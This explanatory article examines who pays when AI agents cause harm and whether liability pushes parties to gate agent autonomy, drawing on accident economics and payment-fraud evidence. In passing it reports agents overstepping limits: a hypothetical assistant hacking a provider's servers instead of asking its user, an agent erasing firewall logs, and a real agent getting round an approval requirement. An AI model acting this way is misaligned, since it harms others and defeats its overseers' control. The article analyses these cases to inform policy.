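# Liability for AI Agent Harms and the Incentive to Limit Agent Autonomy

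## AI agents, gates on their autonomy, and the parties who may have to pay

Liability for AI agent harms concerns who must pay when an AI agent causes a loss, and how the prospect of paying affects what people let agents do. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools over several steps, with limited human involvement. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which by itself only produces text. Tools are software that the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a payment service. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffolding" to mean the tools and the code that connects them to the model.

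An agent works in a loop. Someone gives it a goal in plain language, and the model proposes a step. The scaffolding carries out that step with a tool and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. The loop ends when the model treats the task as complete or when something stops it. Coding assistants work this way, and so do many customer service agents and the personal assistants that book restaurants.

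### How acting through tools creates losses

A chatbot's wrong answer changes nothing until somebody acts on it, and that person may catch the mistake first. An AI agent can act on the mistake itself. If a model wrongly concludes that a database table is obsolete, a chatbot can only tell the user so, but an agent with permission to delete the table can do so before anyone checks. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) draws the same contrast. It is a discussion paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), based on meetings of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives.

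The lack of human review also matters legally. When a person acts on a bad answer, a court can ask whether that person was careful. An agent may take a harmful step that nobody reviewed, and IMDA's working group warns that reduced human involvement can diffuse accountability.

How much an agent can destroy depends heavily on its permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from four other countries, gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and is allowed to write anywhere on an organisation's file systems. An insider without special authority asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, erasing the record of what passed through the firewall. It understood the request, but it had a permission that its job did not require.

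IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an earlier guide for organisations that deploy agents, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Its action-space is what it has permission to do, including which systems it can reach and whether it can change data there or only read it. Its autonomy is the degree to which it chooses its own steps. IMDA treats a wide action-space mainly as making mistakes more harmful, especially when nobody can undo the action, and greater autonomy as making them more likely. An agent that follows a fixed procedure but can wire money therefore poses a different kind of risk from one that chooses its own steps but can only read public web pages.

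Errors can also spread from one agent to others. In another of IMDA's examples, one agent invents an inventory figure and downstream agents order far too much or too little stock. A person who read the figure in a report might have questioned it before placing an order.

### Gates

A gate is any check that restricts what an agent may do alone. The main kinds are these:

- An approval step makes the agent wait for a person to agree, for example before it deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount.
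- A tool restriction withholds a tool or narrows it. A coding agent might be able to read a company's database but have no means of writing to it.
- A spending limit caps the money an agent can commit. In a hypothetical case from IMDA's discussion paper, a user called Alice gives her assistant the details of a credit card with a payment limit.
- A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment with little or no access to the network or to real data, so that if the agent runs faulty code there, the damage stays inside.
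- Monitoring that can halt the agent follows its actions as they happen and cuts it off, say after repeated attempts to open a system it has no right to enter. A log that someone reads the following week does not count as a gate, because the harm has already happened.

An instruction to the model is weaker than most of these gates. Alice also tells her assistant to check with her before any high-impact action. One midnight it needs her details to book a class, but the cloud service that stores them is down for maintenance, so it hacks into the provider's servers. It writes in its reasoning that it would normally ask her, but that she is asleep and the class may fill up. Her instruction worked only as long as the model followed it, whereas the limit on the card applies whatever the model does. The difference is one of degree, because software checks can have holes too. The working group heard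 of a real agent that got round an approval requirement.

Gates that require human approval slow the work down, and people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without checking. IMDA concedes in its framework that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners nevertheless advise organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A business that followed this advice strictly would give up many of the uses for which companies now buy agents. Someone therefore has to decide how much convenience to give up for how much protection, and liability might influence that decision.

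### The parties and a running case

A hypothetical firm maintains software for other companies. It uses a coding agent that a system provider built on a model developer's model. The agent can delete a client's database, which would cost the client $2 million. The client has a contract with the firm but none with the system provider or the model developer.

IMDA's discussion paper sorts the actors around an agent into seven categories, all of which can appear in this case.

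| Party | Role | In the running case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Trains the model on which the agent runs | The company behind the coding agent's model |
| Tooling provider | Supplies tools that agents can call | The maker of the software that connects the agent to databases |
| Platform provider | Offers a platform on which others build agents | The host of the agent-building platform, if the system provider used one |
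| System provider | Builds the agent product by joining a model to tools, instructions and default settings | The seller of the coding agent |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work in its own business | The firm |
| End user | Gives the agent its task and may approve its steps | An engineer at the firm |
| Third party | Suffers harm without having a contract with those who built or ran the agent | The client's own customers, if the deletion hurts them too |

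The client is hard to place in this scheme because it can rely on its contract when it complains to the firm but, like any third party, has no contract with the system provider or the model developer.

IMDA presents its categories as archetypes rather than legal definitions, and one company can hold several roles. OpenAI is both model developer and system provider because it trains the GPT models and sells ChatGPT, a finished product built on them. A firm that builds a coding agent for its own use is both system provider and deployer. Combined roles matter here because the party that pays for a harm can then also be the one that controls the agent. Other arrangements divide payment and control among more parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* raises the case of a business that builds an agent on an open model, one that anyone can download, and runs it on a cloud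 company's machines. IMDA's seven categories do not include a separate one for the cloud host, and it is unclear what the host should owe if the agent harms another company.

### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. To win a negligence claim, the client would have to show, for instance, that a careful firm would not have let an agent delete live data without asking anyone. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Product liability makes producers liable for harm caused by defective products. It is commonly strict, but the claimant still has to show a defect.

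When several parties are responsible for the same loss, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole amount from any one of them. The party that pays must then recover the others' shares. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the model, the product's settings or the engineer's instructions caused most of the damage, but the party with the most money may have to pay first, whatever its role.

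Contracts can shift the loss again through indemnities and liability caps. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. A liability cap limits what one party can owe the other, often to the fees for a set period. A contract ordinarily binds only its parties, so a cap agreed between the firm and the system provider does not by itself limit what the client can claim from either.

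A party's liability share is the fraction of the loss that it bears after lawsuits, contracts and insurance. The defendant in the first lawsuit may end up with a small share. For example, if the client sues the firm and wins, but the system provider has agreed to indemnify the firm, the provider may bear much of the cost even though the client never sued it.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

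In 2026, AI agents gained access to more websites, accounts and other working systems, and AI companies disclosed several cases in which their models had hacked into systems belonging to others. The US administration, meanwhile, made liability its preferred answer to AI risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quoted him refusing to give AI companies a "liability shield". Bessent added that the companies "can slow down any time they want to."

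A policy of relying on lawsuits needs a defendant, and American law does not make clear who, if anyone, is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, relays a Bloomberg report that it is uncertain whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would have to pay. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. The Houston law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something a human would be prosecuted for, and that nobody might be liable for it under current law. On 2 December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still saw essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

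Lawmakers had begun to respond, though they did not all target the same party. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill in late September that would hold AI firms liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) reads the law as based on a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, one or more of whom are liable. Barring that defence does not settle how the three should divide liability. In the European Union, new product liability rules apply to AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

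### The claim in two parts

People who expect liability to make AI agents safer assume that the party that bears the loss will put the strictest gates on an agent's autonomy. This makes agents safer only if that party is also able to impose gates.

The first part is an appealing prediction. According to Axios, making companies pay for harm may be one of the strongest incentives to prevent it, because it gives them a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release. "Hardest" compares the parties. In the running case, if the firm expects to bear most of the $2 million, it should want stricter limits on the agent than the system provider does.

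The second part of the claim is a condition that public debate tends to take for granted. Bessent's remark that the companies can slow down whenever they like assumes that those who would pay can also impose the limits. That is plausible for the pace at which a company trains new models. It is much less plausible for a permission that an engineer switches on inside some other company's database, which the model developer may not even know exists. IMDA's discussion paper gives another reason for doubt. The working group expected parties with more resources and better lawyers to push liability down the chain through their terms of use, onto smaller actors with less control. The first part of the claim could then be true without making agents any safer, because the party that wants the gate cannot install it and the party that could install it has little to lose.

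The claim also concerns only deterrence, which is one of several purposes of liability. IMDA's group listed accountability, compensation and deterrence as reasons to impose liability, and innovation as a consideration against it. A rule can compensate the client without doing much to prevent the next loss. If a law made the richest company in the chain pay the client at once, whether the next agent ran behind a stricter gate would still depend on what that company could change. If the client can recover from nobody, it bears the entire $2 million loss and has every reason to want an approval step before any deletion, but it can influence the agent's settings only through the terms it negotiated in its contract with the firm.

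## Why the party that pays for harm has reason to gate

The economics of accident law is the source of the prediction that whoever pays for an agent's harm will restrict the agent most. Writers in this field reason that a party that would have to pay for a loss has a reason to compare the cost of a precaution with how much it lowers the expected loss. The theory supports the prediction well when one party controls the only useful gate, but much less well when several parties each control one.

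### The Hand formula

The best-known version of the comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. A tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster employed by the tug's charterer adjusted the barge's mooring lines carelessly, and it broke loose with five others. A tanker's propeller then tore a hole in it. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left the previous afternoon. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too.

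Under Hand's formula, the barge's owner is negligent if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability that the barge will break away (P) times the injury if it does (L). Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, and held only that this barge should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The barge's owner, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug each had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

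In the running case, L is $2 million and B is the yearly cost of a gate. Hand's P is the whole probability of an accident, but a gate rarely removes all of it, so it is useful to compare B with how much the gate lowers the expected loss.

### One party and one gate

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) surveys the economic model that grew out of this idea. Let x be what a party spends on precaution and p(x) the probability of a loss L at that level of spending. The total cost to everyone is x + p(x)·L. A party that must pay for the whole loss bears this same cost, so the level of spending that minimizes its own cost also minimizes the total.

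Most parties around an agent expect to pay only part of a loss. Liability caps, insurance and a lack of money to pay can all reduce what a party bears. A party with liability share s therefore minimises

x + s·p(x)·L

A party adds precaution until the last dollar spent reduces its own expected liability by only a dollar. Shavell assumes that each additional dollar lowers the probability of harm by less than the one before. A party that bears half the loss gains only half as much from each reduction in risk, so it stops spending sooner than a party that bears all of it. Precaution therefore rises with s, the share of the loss the party bears, which is the first part of the claim.

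A gate usually can't be built in part, so the choice is often whether to build it at all. Suppose that requiring approval before any deletion costs $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of losing the client's database, a $2 million loss, from 4% to 1%. The expected yearly loss falls from $80,000 to $20,000, so the gate saves $60,000 and is worth building. But a party that bears a share s of the loss saves only s × $60,000, which exceeds $30,000 only if s is greater than one half. A firm that expects to bear 45% of the loss would save $27,000, so it would leave the gate out.

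The threshold depends on what the gate costs. If the system provider could build the same approval step into its product for $6,000 per client, it would do so whenever it bore more than 10% of the cost of the harm. A provider bearing 11% would then gate the agent, while a firm bearing 45% would not. The party that bears the largest share will therefore gate most strictly only if the parties face similar costs for the gate.

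In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi drew a policy from this difference in costs. He argued that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident for the least money, because that party then has an incentive to take the cheapest effective precaution. Shavell points out that this idea assumes each party could prevent the accident alone with a single step, so that only one of them needs to act. A sandbox that made deletion impossible would be such a step, since adding an approval step would provide no further protection.

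The share in the formula is also an expected share, so it shrinks if victims are unlikely to sue. In Shavell's example, a $100 loss is certain unless the injurer takes a $1 precaution, which cuts its probability to 1%. If suing would cost the victim $200, the victim won't sue, so the injurer has no reason to spend the $1. A credible threat to sue would reduce the total cost from $100 to about $4. The operators of an agent that causes small losses to thousands of people could be in the same position as this injurer.

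Parties also have reasons to be careful that don't depend on a court. A maintenance firm whose agent destroys a client's database will probably lose the client. Shavell makes a similar point about driving, where fear of injury may do more for safety than fear of lawsuits. The formula covers only the effect of liability, so it doesn't fully predict how many gates a company will build.

### Three parties with a gate each

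Agent losses often differ from Calabresi's simple case because several precautions are worth taking at once. Suppose the model developer can monitor for destructive commands, the system provider can add an approval step, and the firm can narrow the agent's access to the database. With none of these gates, the chance of the $2 million loss is 10%. Each gate costs its builder $30,000 a year and cuts that chance by three percentage points.

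| Gates built | Yearly chance of loss | Expected loss | Cost of gates | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| One | 7% | $140,000 | $30,000 | $170,000 |
| Two | 4% | $80,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| Three | 1% | $20,000 | $90,000 | $110,000 |

Each of the three gates costs $30,000 and saves $60,000, so all three are worth building. But a party gains from building its own gate only if it bears more than half the loss. Since the shares cannot total more than the whole loss, at most one party can bear that much, and at least two gates go unbuilt however a law or contract divides the loss. With equal thirds, each party would spend $30,000 to save itself $20,000, so none of them builds a gate. Placing the entire loss on the richest party leads only that party to build one.

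Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) contains the general form of this problem. Holmström studied people who produce something together when an observer can see their total output but not each person's effort. His theorem states that if the members divide exactly what they produce among themselves, no way of dividing it gives all of them an incentive to make the efficient effort. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) restates the theorem and fills gaps in its proof.

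A team member works hard enough only if their own pay rises by a full dollar when the team's output rises by a dollar. That must hold for every member, so a team of three would have to pay out three extra dollars for each extra dollar it earned. Border warns that this short argument covers only smooth pay rules. The complete proof also covers bonuses and sudden drops in pay, and relies on the fact that nobody can tell who slacked. A shortfall must therefore cost every member enough to deter that member, and those deductions add up to more than the shortfall.

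An accident loss can be treated as negative output. To motivate all three parties in the running case, a fixed sharing rule would have to charge each of them more than $1 million, or more than $3 million in total, for a $2 million loss. Holmström's solution is to drop the requirement that the charges add up to the loss. In the accident setting, the surplus could go to the state, since a client that received $3 million for a $2 million loss might welcome the deletion. Rasmusen (1987), also writing about the theorem, opened with Mark Twain's remark that France had few railway accidents because "someb[od]y has to hang for it". An official's punishment comes on top of the passengers' compensation, so the total penalty can exceed the damage.

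### Charging whoever skipped a reasonable gate

A negligence rule can give all three parties reason to build their gates without making them pay more in total than the client lost. Suppose each party is liable for the client's whole loss if it skips its gate and owes nothing otherwise. If the other two have built theirs, a party that skips its gate faces a 4% chance of paying $2 million. That is an expected cost of $80,000, compared with $30,000 for the gate.

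Skipping the gate together is not stable either. If two parties skip it, their combined expected loss is $140,000, so at least one of them expects to pay $70,000 or more and would do better to build a gate. If all three skip it, at least one expects to pay about $67,000 or more and would also do better to build. The only stable outcome is for all three to build gates.

In *Joint Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) reach the same result for two companies that dump waste in one landfill. If courts set the standard of care at the right level and liability is joint and several, both companies comply, and no other outcome is stable. This result depends on joint and several liability. If a party that alone skipped its gate owed only a third of the loss, it would expect to pay about $27,000, less than the price of the gate. Kornhauser and Revesz also find that under strict liability with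 shared damages, both companies dump too much, because part of the cost of each company's extra waste falls on the other.

Holmström's theorem does not rule out the negligence result, because a court that can see who skipped a gate has information that the observer in his model lacks. The court can therefore base each party's share on its conduct. A party that built its gate owes nothing, and a party that was the only one not to build its gate owes the whole loss. The three companies that each bore a third of the loss in *Carroll Towing* had all been at fault, whereas a contract that fixed those shares in advance would make each party pay its third however careful it had been.

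Courts need a lot of information to apply this solution. Under strict liability, as Shavell notes, a court needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence it must also know what level of care was worthwhile and what the defendant did. With three gates, the court would need the cost of each, the protection each adds when the others are working, and proof of which were running on the day of the deletion. It could hardly tell from a log whether an engineer who clicked "approve" had read the request. Courts cannot enforce care that they cannot observe, and Shavell gives the comparable example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror.

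A court can remove the incentive completely by wrongly deciding that the approval step is unnecessary, perhaps because few competitors have one. The system provider can then leave it out without owing anything. Hand found no general rule about absent attendants even for barges, after reviewing more than a dozen earlier decisions, one of them from 1843. Judges deciding what counts as a reasonable gate on a coding agent have much less experience to draw on.

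Another drawback of negligence is that it can produce good gates and still leave the victim of an accident uncompensated. When all three parties comply, a 1% chance of loss remains, and the client bears it.

### How much agents are used

The remaining risk also affects how many agents people run. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes how much care a party takes from how much it engages in the activity. A careful driver who owes nothing for unavoidable accidents will ignore them when deciding how far to drive. Under strict liability the driver pays for those accidents too, so a trip has to be worth its full cost, including the danger to pedestrians.

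Suppose only the firm has a gate, and the gate is in place. The gate costs $30,000 a year and leaves $20,000 of expected loss, so running the agent costs $50,000 in all, which is more than the $40,000 it earns the firm. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only for the gate, so it can keep running the agent at a profit of $10,000. Only under strict liability does the firm also pay for the expected loss. It would then lose $10,000 by running the agent, so it would switch the agent off, which is the most complete restriction possible.

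The difference between the two rules matters most for strangers. In Shavell's analysis, customers who know the risk treat it as part of the price, as diners might with the chance of food poisoning. A client that understood the remaining $20,000 of risk would pay less for the firm's service, so the firm would bear the cost under either rule. A client that underestimated the risk would buy too much of the service. The client's own customers don't choose the agent or pay the firm for it, so they can't respond to the risk by paying less. If the firm owes them nothing for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, those who decide how much to use the agent can ignore these customers' losses.

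Strict liability can make victims careless. A client that receives full compensation for deleted data has little reason to pay for backups. Courts can address this with a defence of contributory negligence, which denies recovery to a victim who failed to take reasonable care. But a client with adequate backups would still have no reason to limit how much data it exposed to agents. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm can give both parties all the right incentives, because "injurers and victims cannot each bear all accident losses." The same obstacle underlies Holmström's theorem, published two years later.

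Strict liability therefore includes the remaining risk in the cost of using agents, but if several parties share liability, it might not lead any of them to build a gate. Negligence can lead several parties to build gates, but it leaves the remaining risk out of the cost of using agents. Legal costs don't settle the choice, because Shavell expects more lawsuits under strict liability and more expensive ones under negligence. He also cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

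American courts also restrict strict liability to activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a logical error. This requirement would weaken the case for strict liability for AI agents as more businesses used them and the number of accidents grew.

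### Bargaining over who builds the gate

These calculations assume that the parties take the legal rule as given. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) considers what happens if they can make a deal. His example is a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, he pays $3 in damages for the third steer. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 not to keep it, and he gives up that money by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so the legal rule changes how money is divided between the neighbours but not the size of the herd.

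The same reasoning applies to a single gate. If the firm bears the $2 million loss, it spends $30,000 on the approval step to save $60,000. If the client bears the loss, it can offer the firm, say, $40,000 a year to build the step, and both gain. Bargaining can also solve the three-party problem, because a party bearing the whole loss would pay each of the other two up to $60,000 for a gate that costs $30,000. If bargaining were free and reliable, the initial allocation of liability would not affect how many gates exist.

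Coase recognized that bargaining has costs, which he lists as finding the other parties, telling them what one wants, negotiating, writing a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. When these costs exceed the gain from a deal, the deal doesn't happen, and the initial allocation of rights affects the outcome.

Bargaining is usually too costly for strangers. A person whose records are in the client's database may not know that a coding agent can reach it, and the firm cannot identify everyone its agent might harm and negotiate with each of them beforehand. Shavell's 1980 article excludes such deals from its model for this reason. Strangers therefore cannot buy a gate, even one that would save them far more than it costs.

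Companies in the supply chain can at least find each other, but they still have difficulty inspecting each other's work. If the firm pays the model developer for better monitoring, it needs some way to check that the monitoring works. Coase observed that a single company can sometimes replace such bargains with an internal decision. A company that is both system provider and deployer can order its engineers to install the approval step without negotiating a price.

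### Could liability produce too many gates?

Critics of strict liability can use Coase's argument that harm is reciprocal, since protecting one party means restricting another. Every approval step prevents some losses and delays some useful work. If the party deciding whether to require approval pays for the losses but not for the delays, it will require approval too often.

A firm that pays for harm may build a gate that costs more than the harm it prevents, if other people bear part of the cost. Suppose an approval step costs the firm $30,000 a year and prevents $60,000 of expected loss, but also slows repairs, and the delays cost the client's customers $45,000 a year. The total cost is $75,000, so the gate should not be built. A firm that bears the whole loss but none of the customers' costs will build it anyway, because it compares $60,000 with $30,000.

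A smaller liability share would improve the decision. If the firm were liable for 40% of the loss, the gate would save it only $24,000, less than the $30,000 it pays for the gate, so it would leave the wasteful gate out. The firm chooses correctly when its share of the loss matches its share of the gate's full cost, which here is 40% ($30,000 of $75,000). Full liability therefore gives the right incentive only to a party that also bears the full cost of restricting the agent.

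How serious the objection is depends on who pays for the harm. A deployer can often charge its clients for faster work, so it loses business when a gate slows the agent and has reason to gate sparingly. A model developer may receive only a small usage fee from an agent that saves another company hundreds of thousands of dollars. If that developer had to cover every loss, its cheapest option could be to restrict the agent heavily or refuse the customer, even when the agent's work was worth the risk.

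In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model a user, an agent provider and a platform where the user has an account. In their model, if the platform can block agents at will, users and providers invest too little in useful automation, because the platform can shut them out after they have spent the money. If users can admit any agent they like, the provider invests too little in safety, because part of the harm falls on others. Zhang and Xu propose protected access for agents that meet verifiable safety requirements. Their simulations illustrate the mechanism but do not measure how large either effect is in practice.

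Negligence offers a partial remedy, since a court can count everyone's inconvenience as part of Hand's burden. Hand remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". A court that understood the gate's full $75,000 cost would not find the firm negligent for leaving it out. But a firm that cannot predict the court's view has a strong reason to build the gate anyway. The gate costs the firm $30,000, while leaving it out has an expected cost of $80,000 if the court would find the firm negligent. The firm will therefore build the wasteful gate whenever it puts the chance of such a finding above 37.5%.

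## What earlier shifts of liability did to safety controls

Payment fraud offers some of the best evidence on whether companies respond to liability as the economic model predicts. Banks and card networks track their fraud losses, the rules on who pays for them have differed between countries or changed on known dates, and several parties can each install controls against fraud. Automated driving resembles AI agents more closely, but there is much less evidence from it.

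### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

In the early 1990s, American and British banks ran similar cash machines under nearly opposite rules. An American court had believed a customer who denied making a withdrawal, even though the bank's experts said she must have made it. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had stolen the money. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) examined how criminals and bank employees actually took the money.

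The banks controlled most of the useful safeguards, since they issued the cards and PINs, ran the computers and supervised the staff. Anderson credits the American rule with encouraging banks to adopt encryption and video. Some customers lied, but he estimates that this cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

The British practice also kept banks ignorant of their own failures. Branches turned complaints away and nobody recorded them centrally, so the banks could not follow patterns of fraud. Most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work. The banks blamed customer carelessness, arguing that a computer fault would scatter the withdrawals across the country. But thefts by branch staff also showed up near the customer's home. In June 1992 a minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. After hundreds of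 customers sued, the official figure rose to 1 in 34,000, or about 88 a day. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000, or 300 a day.

Britain, Norway and the Netherlands made customers prove that the bank was wrong. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson reports that banks in all three countries grew careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to act. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. This puzzled him, because American banks had more to lose and so should have spent more. In *Security Economics*, he recalls the economist Hal Varian's explanation that the law had shielded British banks and made them lazy.

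Laziness explains the fraud better than it explains the higher spending. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* gives a further reason for the spending, which is that many security systems serve to shed liability at least as much as to reduce risk. A bank might pay well for a system that looked infallible in court even if it stopped little theft. The economic model misses this kind of spending because it assumes that every dollar spent on precaution is protective. An approval step that exists mainly to let a company blame the engineer who clicked "approve" would be spending of the same kind.

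The comparison covers only a few countries, and they differed in more than their refund rules. Anderson notes that organised crime ignored cash machines in many countries for years, and that losses rose dramatically once it took an interest in them. He was also an expert for the customers suing the British banks. Liability did not make American banks careful in every respect. At least 1,000 of them processed their own card transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 of their processing centres had installed security modules, the locked devices that hide PINs and encryption keys from a bank's own programmers.

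### Chip cards in American shops

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds fixed data that a criminal can copy onto another card. A chip is much harder to counterfeit, but it helps only if the bank has put one in the card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. Before October 2015, the American bank that issued a card usually covered the loss when somebody used a copy in a shop. From 1 October, the card networks charged that loss to whichever side had not adopted the chip, so a shop without a chip terminal had to pay if it swiped a counterfeit of a chip card.

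This works much like a negligence rule but is easier to apply, because the networks decided in advance which precaution counted and the payment record shows whether each side took it.

Merchants and card issuers both adopted the chip. Visa (2018) counted 392,000 merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 2.9 million in March 2018. The number of Visa chip cards rose from 159 million to 484 million over the same period. But in March 2019, three and a half years after the change, about a quarter of American storefronts still did not take chips, according to Visa figures reported by PYMNTS, a payments news site. For a small shop that rarely saw a counterfeit card, the likely fraud losses may have been less than the cost of a new terminal.

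Counterfeit fraud fell by 80% between the third quarters of 2015 and 2018 at merchants that had fully adopted chips, but by 48% across all merchants, according to Visa figures reported in PYMNTS's *Visa: EMV Cuts Card-Present Counterfeit Fraud By 80 Pct*. The 48% figure is the better guide to the rule's effect, because a criminal with a copied card could avoid shops with chip terminals and use one without. That would reduce fraud at the merchants that had adopted chips but would not reduce the total.

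Criminals could also move online, where purchases don't use the chip. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) uses card network data to compare the year of the change with the year after it.

| Card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote, mostly online or by phone | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
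| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |
| Fraud per $10,000 of card payments | $13.55 | $13.46 |

In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion but remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, a net increase of $0.40 billion. It is hard to tell how much of the remote increase came from criminals whom the chip had driven out of shops, because online shopping was growing anyway and card fraud had been rising since at least 2012. But the rate of fraud on remote payments also rose, to $18.71 per $10,000, so growth in online sales can't explain all of it. The two years also cover only the start of the change, since chip payments made up 26% of the value of in-person card payments in 2016.

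The rule did not lead companies to install every useful control in shops either. Unlike a chip alone, a PIN helps against a thief who holds the real card. But the counterfeit rule depended only on the chip, and most American banks issued chip credit cards that needed no PIN. In 2015, fraud accounted for $3.99 of every $10,000 that customers paid or withdrew in person with a PIN, compared with $12.78 for in-person payments without one, though some of that gap may reflect differences between the cards and purchases involved.

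### Bank transfer scams in the United Kingdom

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as a builder with an unpaid invoice. Because the victim approves the transfer, these scams resemble losses that occur when an end user clicks "approve" on an AI agent's request without understanding it.

The firm sending a payment can warn the customer or delay the transfer, and the firm receiving it can look for accounts that criminals use to collect stolen money. Before October 2024, many large British banks followed a voluntary code for refunding scam victims, and receiving firms generally paid nothing. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of what their customers lost to these scams, while firms outside it refunded 17%.

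Since 7 October 2024, the sending firm has had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams in the UK within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving firm bears half the cost. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was not cautious enough unless that customer is vulnerable. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, covers the first year.

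Firms strengthened their controls by improving their monitoring of transactions and customers, buying outside tools, delaying risky payments and hiring specialists to talk victims out of paying. One firm that had stayed outside the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that its chief executive led a review because of the new financial exposure. It then built new detection models and a way to hold suspicious payments, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast.

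Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, from its 2023 level. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates of incoming fraud by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%, and some not at all.

That pattern fits the theory, but it would probably appear to some extent without a new rule, because firms with weak controls have more room to improve and an unusually bad year tends to precede a better one. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Losses had already fallen by 18% in the first half of 2024, before firms had to refund anyone, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026). Some firms may have been preparing for the rule, which the regulator had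 finalised in December 2023, but other causes could have contributed.

Better evidence comes from firms that had followed the voluntary code. They already refunded many of their own customers, so the new rule changed their liability for outgoing scams only a little, but it raised their share for incoming scams from almost nothing to half. These firms said the rule supported their existing plans for outgoing controls, but its clearest effect was on incoming controls. One said that without the rule it would not have made major changes to how it caught criminals' accounts while running another large programme. Since each firm faced both kinds of scam, differences between firms cannot easily explain this contrast.

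The British results are compatible with the economic model's prediction that an equal split leaves some worthwhile controls unbuilt. Bearing half of each loss made many controls worth buying for receiving firms, which had previously had little financial reason to buy them. The evaluation cannot show how many more they would have bought if they had borne the full loss.

The rule seems to have caused little of the carelessness that critics of full compensation expect. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been cautious enough, although some firms said this exception was hard to use. Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, and people who don't know they are protected are unlikely to take more risks because of it.

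As with chip cards, some of the harm may have moved. The rule does not cover transfers abroad, and losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. It also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and scams that used them grew from roughly £59 million to £153 million, though that growth began in 2023. Frontier Economics estimates that the new controls and paperwork cost £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused all of the rise in international scams, and if unreported scams fell as much as reported ones, the net effect would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the policy was probably worthwhile, because scams would otherwise have grown.

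The Payment Systems Regulator was less cautious when it announced these results, saying that reimbursement "is working". But firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter since the rule began, according to Plenitude Consulting. That total depends on when firms close claims, so it doesn't prove that scams are increasing, but it is a reason not to assume that the first year's fall will last.

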